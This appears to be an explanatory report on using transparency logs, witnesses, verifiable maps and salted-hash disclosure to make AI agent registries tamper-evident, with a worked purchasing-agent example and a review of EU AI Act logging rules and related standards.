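Much of the network is still experimental. IPng Networks runs one witness for testing and another for staging, the step before full service. It tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs, far more than agent registries are likely to need soon. Its production witness has no launch date. According to Transparency.dev, the Google team also lists only development and staging witnesses and is still preparing a production one. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs and says a failure will not page anyone.

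The same Google team designed a small dedicated device called the ArmoredWitness. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 of them, but counts them as one organisation for reputation purposes because one team is responsible for them all. A registry should also count witnesses by organisation, and should exclude any organisation whose agents it lists.

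### An old checkpoint with good signatures

The log's operator may be able to hide the new limit from the buyer on 10 March without a split view. It could send the buyer the checkpoint of 2 March, which every witness countersigned before the change. The signatures would be genuine, and the February entry would be in the tree.

Valsorda at first overlooked the need to check a checkpoint's age in the directory's monitoring software, so an operator could have hidden new entries by serving an old checkpoint. The fix was 15 lines of code that check the times witnesses include in their countersignatures. A log also has to publish a fresh checkpoint regularly even when it has no new entries, or readers will reject it as stale. Valsorda's log does so at least once a day.

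A fresh checkpoint doesn't show that the $500 entry is the latest one about the purchasing agent, because the entry's inclusion proof stays valid after the supplier registers a new limit. Valsorda's directory has the same limitation, since a user can verify that an encryption key is in the log but not whether its owner has replaced it.

### Proving which entry is the latest

Messaging apps had to solve this problem because each user needs the current encryption keys of the people they write to. Meunier and Galicer explain in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that users otherwise have to trust the company to distribute the right keys. A dishonest company could hand out its own key and read the messages. *VCT* (2026) reports that CONIKS, a 2015 research design, lets users check that the company presents their keys consistently, without relying on an outside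 body to watch every entry. Apple, WhatsApp and Signal have since deployed systems of this type, known as key transparency.

A verifiable map is a Merkle tree in which the hash of an entry's name determines where the entry must go. The map Google describes has one place for each of the 2^256 possible hashes. Nearly all of these places are empty, so a computer can still calculate the top hash. Because each entry has only one possible place, the map's operator can prove that an entry is absent by showing that its place is empty. An ordinary log can't prove this, because the entry could be anywhere in it.

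*Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) combines a map with a log. Each name has versions numbered from 0, and each pair of name and version has its own place in the map. Whenever the map changes, its new top hash and the time go into an append-only log. To find the latest version, a user's software looks up versions 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on until one is absent, then searches between that version and the last one it found. If the latest is version 6, the proofs show that 0, 1 and 3 are present, 7 is absent, and 5 and 6 are present.

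A registry could use the purchasing agent's name in the same way. The February declaration would be version 0, and the $50,000 limit, if the supplier registered it on 3 March, would be version 1. When the buyer asks for the latest version on 10 March, the answers would be:

| Version | True answer | Answer needed to present $500 as current |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ($500) | Present | Present |
| 1 ($50,000) | Present | Absent |
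| 3 | Absent | Not needed |
| 2 | Absent | Not needed |

The supplier can't present its $500 entry as current, because no valid proof can show that version 1 is absent from a map that contains it. The buyer's software would reject the February entry without reading the rest of the log. It would also compare the time of the newest log entry with its own clock, so it would reject a map from before 3 March too.

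This requires one name for all of an agent's versions. Agent Name Service puts the version in an agent's full name, so the map should use the agent's domain instead. If each version had a separate name, the $500 entry would be the latest under its name because it would be the only one.

### Who checks the map?

The registry's operator might also delete version 1 from the map after the insurer has seen it. The log would still record every top hash in order, and ordinary witnesses would not detect the deletion because they check the log but not changes inside the map.

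In messaging, the owner of a name is expected to notice if a version is removed. McMillion has owners regularly check that their latest version is still in place, and has people who looked up a very recent version check later that it is still there. Users have good reason to check because their own keys are at stake, but the supplier lacks that incentive because it benefits if version 1 disappears. The insurer might check back, but a registry shouldn't depend on that.

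It would do better to appoint an outside auditor to check every change to the map. Cloudflare has done this for WhatsApp's key directory since September 2024, and The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* describes a similar arrangement at Signal in 2026. Cloudflare checks that each batch of updates is consistent with all earlier records, then signs it. It sees only cryptographic proofs, not phone numbers, keys or messages.

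A registry could use that separation to hide approval limits from attackers. It could show the $500 figure only to the supplier's customers, and an auditor who never sees the figure could still check that the map keeps every version. However, outsiders could no longer spot a suspicious limit.

McMillion and Linker let a log's operator set a maximum lifetime for entries, after which the operator may discard them. That suits encryption keys but not agents' declarations, which buyers may need in later disputes.

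Existing logs may not need to be rebuilt to support searches that provably return every matching entry. Valsorda and others are developing Verifiable Indexes, which would add such searches to an ordinary log. They expected the indexes to be ready for production before the end of 2026.

### When someone steals a key

A thief with the log's signing key can sign a checkpoint for any history, but can't get honest witnesses to countersign a checkpoint that conflicts with what they have already seen. The thief could instead add a false entry to the real history and have the witnesses countersign that. The witnesses would then refuse the genuine operator's next checkpoint, and the operator would discover the theft.

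A stolen supplier key is harder to deal with. Until the supplier revokes the key, the thief's declarations can't be distinguished from the supplier's own, and the 1F916 Protocol Project concedes that registries can shorten this period but not eliminate it. Its format records each revocation in the log, so anyone can tell which entries came before it. This also makes it harder for a supplier to falsely blame a thief for its own declaration. If the supplier claimed in April that a thief had signed the $500 declaration, it would have to explain why it had left the entry and the key in place for two months.

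Witnesses change their keys too, and IPng Networks does so every year. An attacker who could edit the list of witness keys could add their own key, so the Agent Record draft recommends that both the old and the new key sign each key change.

### When the algorithms age

AI has made it harder to predict how long a cryptographic algorithm will remain secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use.

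On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's standards for quantum-resistant cryptography were unaffected. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any registry, log or witness is affected.

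Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies had endorsed the US government's call for a faster move to the same standards. They include Google and Cloudflare, which run certificate logs. Some witnesses have begun to prepare. IPng Networks already publishes both an ordinary key and a quantum-resistant key for each of its two working witnesses. The Agent Record draft still specifies a single conventional signature algorithm for agents' keys.

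A log's operator can replace an ageing signature algorithm without re-signing every entry. The operator and witnesses sign the latest checkpoint with keys for the new algorithm while the old one is still secure. The checkpoint's top hash commits to every entry, so these signatures protect the whole history. Someone who later learned to forge the supplier's old signature could not pass off a false declaration as one from February, because it would not be in the tree.

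Replacing the hash function takes more work, because the log's operator has to rehash every original document with the new function, as Haber and Stornetta's renewal scheme implies. Hashing the old hashes isn't enough, because an attacker who found a second settings file with the same old hash could still substitute it. If the registry holds only hashes, the supplier must provide the original settings file, and a supplier in a dispute may claim to have lost it.

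## Who can require operators to log, and what must be disclosed?

Witnesses, maps and consistency proofs protect only the entries that operators submit, so someone has to make operators submit them. Operators can reasonably object that a full public declaration would also inform attackers and competitors. The more a registry publishes, the harder it will be to get operators to join.

### Who could turn away an unregistered agent?

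Chrome can enforce logging because it automatically rejects unlogged certificates when a user tries to connect to a site. Several other parties could refuse unlogged agents in a similar way. The table compares their leverage, whether or not they have used it.

| Party | What it could refuse | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network | To settle an agent's payments | It sees the amount of each payment and could compare it with the declared limit | It acts too late if the buyer pays by monthly invoice |
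| Agent marketplace | To list an agent | One rule covers every agent it lists | It earns money from the operators it would exclude |
| Cloud platform | To host an agent | It could supply a hardware report of the running software | Operators can move to their own servers |
| Large buyer | To deal with an agent | It bears the loss, so it has a reason to check | Its rule binds only its own suppliers |
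| Insurer | To cover a loss | It can demand records before it pays | It often looks closely only after a loss |
| Regulator | Access to a market | It can inspect and fine | Its powers stop at the border and cover only the systems that the law names |

Payment networks and marketplaces are most like browsers, since they could refuse unregistered agents automatically and on behalf of many buyers. But a rule against unregistered agents only requires that an entry exist. The purchasing agent had an entry on 10 March, so it would have passed whichever of the six applied the rule.

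A large buyer could get round this with a contract under which it owes nothing for an order above the latest registered limit unless a signed approval came with the order. If the supplier then raised the limit to $50,000 without registering the change, it would bear the cost of April's $40,000 order. The buyer would need only the registry entry and the order, not proof of the live setting. The supplier would also have a reason to register the change. Small buyers can rarely dictate such terms, but a marketplace could include them in its standard conditions.

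Zhao suggests that procurement teams also ask who writes each record and whether the buyer or its appointed auditor can obtain it. A contract that promises "full audit logs" without specifying both gives the buyer little to enforce.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German engineering association VDE, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks and significant modifications, monitoring systems after their release, and helping organisations oversee the systems they use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the Act also sets minimum contents for the logs, including the identity of the people who verified each result.

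*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the articles on keeping and sharing logs. A provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years. National authorities can obtain both if they give reasons, and must keep what they receive confidential. These articles do not give counterparties the same access.

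The article on logging does not require logs to be tamper-evident. Another article requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. This covers an intruder who raises an approval limit, but not a supplier who raises its own limit.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The delays are 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason.

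A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider that releases an agent in November 2027 may therefore have an incentive to describe later changes as minor.

The purchasing agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules, because ordering parts is not one of the Annex III areas. If so, the Act would not have required the supplier to log its change of 3 March, even if the change had happened in 2028. The high-risk rules could apply if the agent screened job applicants, because Annex III covers recruitment.

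Where the rules do apply, the European Union's AI Office has powers over some systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can seal a company's records during an inspection, order the company to retain data, and fine it for misleading answers. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover to force compliance. The office has five years from an infringement to act, but a provider may be entitled to delete the logs after six months, so an investigation that begins in the second year might have to rely on the technical documentation alone.

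### The EU database of high-risk systems

The same postponed group of duties includes registering high-risk systems in an EU database. Providers must also register systems in an Annex III area that they consider exempt because they pose no significant risk. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes an earlier proposal to drop this second duty on the grounds that it was too burdensome. Lawmakers kept the duty, calling registration crucial for public accountability, but deleted two fields from the form. They did not add a field for earlier versions of an entry.

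A buyer would therefore have to find out whether the database keeps old versions of entries and lets the public read them. If it doesn't, a provider could update its entry and leave the buyer unable to prove what the earlier version contained. Until this is clear, a cautious buyer should save a copy of the entry on the day they rely on it and have the copy timestamped.

### The logging standards

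Two standards, one international and one European, are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering practice. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it can be presumed to comply with the law.

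*Artificial intelligence* (2025), circulated by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is the November 2025 draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970. Under the draft, organisations "shall" identify their requirements for protecting the integrity of logs, and must design logging to represent events accurately. But the draft lists checking logs for tampering only as something logging "can" include. An operator could follow that wording with an ordinary editable database, unless its own risk assessment called for something stronger. The standard has since moved to a final draft, which may differ.

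The European standard, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication forecast for May 2027. Three definitions in this draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, bear on counterparties:

- Integrity means "accuracy and completeness", neither of which a hash chain can guarantee.
- Traceability means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market. That is close to what the buyer wants to know, but the definition does not mention buyers.
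- Harm means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these, so a disputed $40,000 order would probably not qualify.

The draft also covers events that may indicate a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider could avoid the label by planning for a wide range of changes. If its assessment had allowed for any approval limit up to $50,000, raising the limit from $500 to $50,000 might not count.

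In the United States, the draft documentation standard NIST AI 300-1 is voluntary. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that "shall" in their text binds only those who claim to follow it. The draft covers only models, so it excludes even a safety filter supplied with one. NIST found no principled way to include some surrounding components but not others. Organisations can add fields through a supplementary profile. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems in its comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

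| Text | Legal force | What it asks for on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs kept for at least six months, with no mention of tamper evidence |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Indirect, through the European standard | Organisations identify their integrity requirements, and logging can include a check for tampering |
| prEN 18229-1, 2026 draft | Presumption of compliance once cited | A clause on log protection |
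| NIST AI 300-1, 2026 draft | Voluntary | An optional signature on a model's documentation |
| AIMS, the IETF draft on agent identity | None | Audit records "MUST" be tamper-evident |

The clearest demand for tamper evidence is thus in the document with the least legal force. Regulators could easily change that by citing that document, or by adding one sentence to the European standard to require providers to lodge checkpoints with an outside party.

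### Why operators object to publishing

If an approval limit is published, attackers can keep fraudulent orders just below it. Evaluation reports carry a similar risk. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that results that help users judge whether a model is suitable can also help malicious actors.

Competitors can also learn from logs, which is why some DigiCert customers had kept certificates out of them. DigiCert now recommends a separate certificate system for dealings between organisations that still need secrecy. An industry standards body governs that system independently of the browser makers. A strict agent registry could also lead suppliers to avoid it. They might keep private directories for their largest customers, leaving small buyers with nothing to look up.

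The third objection concerns personal data. An approval record may name the employee who approved an order, and EU law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. The AI Act lets data protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs. According to VDE, the draft international standard allows outsiders access to logs only if they can guarantee to delete the logs once they no longer need them. Nobody could guarantee that for a public log with permanent entries.

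### Hiding a limit inside a hash

Publishing only a plain hash of an approval limit does not keep the limit secret. An attacker can hash "$1", "$2" and so on until a result matches the log. There are only a million whole-dollar amounts up to $1 million, and an ordinary laptop can try them all in about a second.

The secret random value that prevents such guessing is called a salt:

```
published value = H(salt, limit)
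```

With a secret salt of 128 bits, the attacker has to guess the salt as well as the limit. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every salt for one possible limit would take about ten billion billion years. Only the supplier's customers receive the salt.

The format needs care, because a careless one would let the supplier cheat. Suppose the software simply writes the limit, adds a salt of any length, and hashes the resulting text:

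```
limit 500      salt 00a7c9...     text hashed: 50000a7c9...
limit 50000    salt a7c9...       text hashed: 50000a7c9...
```

The two texts are identical, so their hashes are too. The supplier could show the buyer a $500 limit and the insurer a $50,000 limit, and both would match the log. Using a fixed-length salt, or putting an unmistakable separator after the limit, prevents this.

Every entry also needs a new salt. If the supplier reused one, any customer who knew it could work out all later limits by guessing. If declarations expire weekly, new salts also prevent competitors from telling a renewal from a new limit, because the supplier publishes a different hash each week whether or not anything has changed. Customers can still tell the difference because they receive the salts.

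### Showing each reader only what it needs

One hash of all the settings forces the supplier to reveal everything or nothing. With selective disclosure, the supplier hashes each field with its own salt and builds a small Merkle tree from the results:

```
h1 = H(salt1, "approval limit: 500 US dollars")
h2 = H(salt2, "exemptions from approval: none")
h3 = H(salt3, "tools: place order, read stock levels")
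h4 = H(salt4, "system prompt: (full text)")
```

The log records only the top hash. To show the buyer the approval limit, the supplier sends that line, its salt and the two hashes needed for an inclusion proof. The system prompt stays secret, but the supplier can reveal it later to an auditor, who can verify that it is the original.

A supplier could abuse this by revealing the $500 limit while withholding an exemption for a whole category of orders, or by putting two approval limits in the tree and showing a different one to each reader. A registry can stop both by publishing a fixed list of fields, giving each field a single position in the tree, and requiring an answer in every field, even if it is "none". The buyer can then ask for the exemptions and treat a refusal as a warning.

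A restricted log lets only customers and auditors read entries, but everyone can see the checkpoints. Outsiders therefore can't scrutinize the entries, which matters less for approval limits than for evaluation scores.

Delayed release restores some of that scrutiny. The supplier could log a salted hash of a limit now and commit to publishing the limit 90 days after replacing it. A laboratory could withhold the details of a successful attack until the supplier had fixed the weakness. If the log includes the release date, anyone can see when an operator misses it. Former customers and researchers can eventually compare the declaration with what they saw, but a buyer who must decide today still needs the details in confidence.

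Salts also help with deletion. The registry can keep personal data outside the log and record only a salted hash of it. After a valid erasure request, every holder destroys the text and the salt, and nobody can then test guesses against the remaining hash. A data protection authority might still regard that hash as personal data, so identifying approvers by role or random code from the start is safer.

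A dishonest supplier might use an erasure request as an excuse to destroy an awkward approval record. EU data protection law exempts data needed for legal claims from erasure, which gives the buyer grounds to keep its own copy.

### What would show that voluntary registration works?

The nearest evidence on voluntary declarations for agents is discouraging, since only about one in eight of the agent skills that Pandey and colleagues could read declared any tools. Most DigiCert customers logged all their certificates before it became compulsory, but this is a poor guide to whether agent operators would log voluntarily, because logging was the default and browsers warned users about sites that opted out.

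A registry's membership figures would be weak evidence of coverage, because they leave out agents that never joined. A group of buyers could instead count how many of the agents they deal with have a current entry. Inspectors would also need to make unannounced checks on a random sample of agents, comparing live settings with declarations. If they checked 150 agents and found no false declarations, the true rate could still be as high as 2 per cent.

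The most revealing figure would be the share of unfavourable changes that operators register. Nearly every operator will log a lower approval limit or a better score. If inspectors found that operators registered 95 per cent of reductions in the limit but only half of the increases, voluntary registration would be missing many of the changes buyers most need to know about.

Careful operators will probably join first, so comparing members with non-members would make the registry look more effective than it is. A marketplace could measure the effect more fairly by making registration compulsory for one randomly chosen group of operators at a time and inspecting all operators throughout. A fall in undeclared changes in each group after registration became compulsory would show that the requirement reduced them more than voluntary good conduct had. If undeclared changes were already rare and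 stayed rare, the marketplace could leave registration voluntary and spend the money on inspections.
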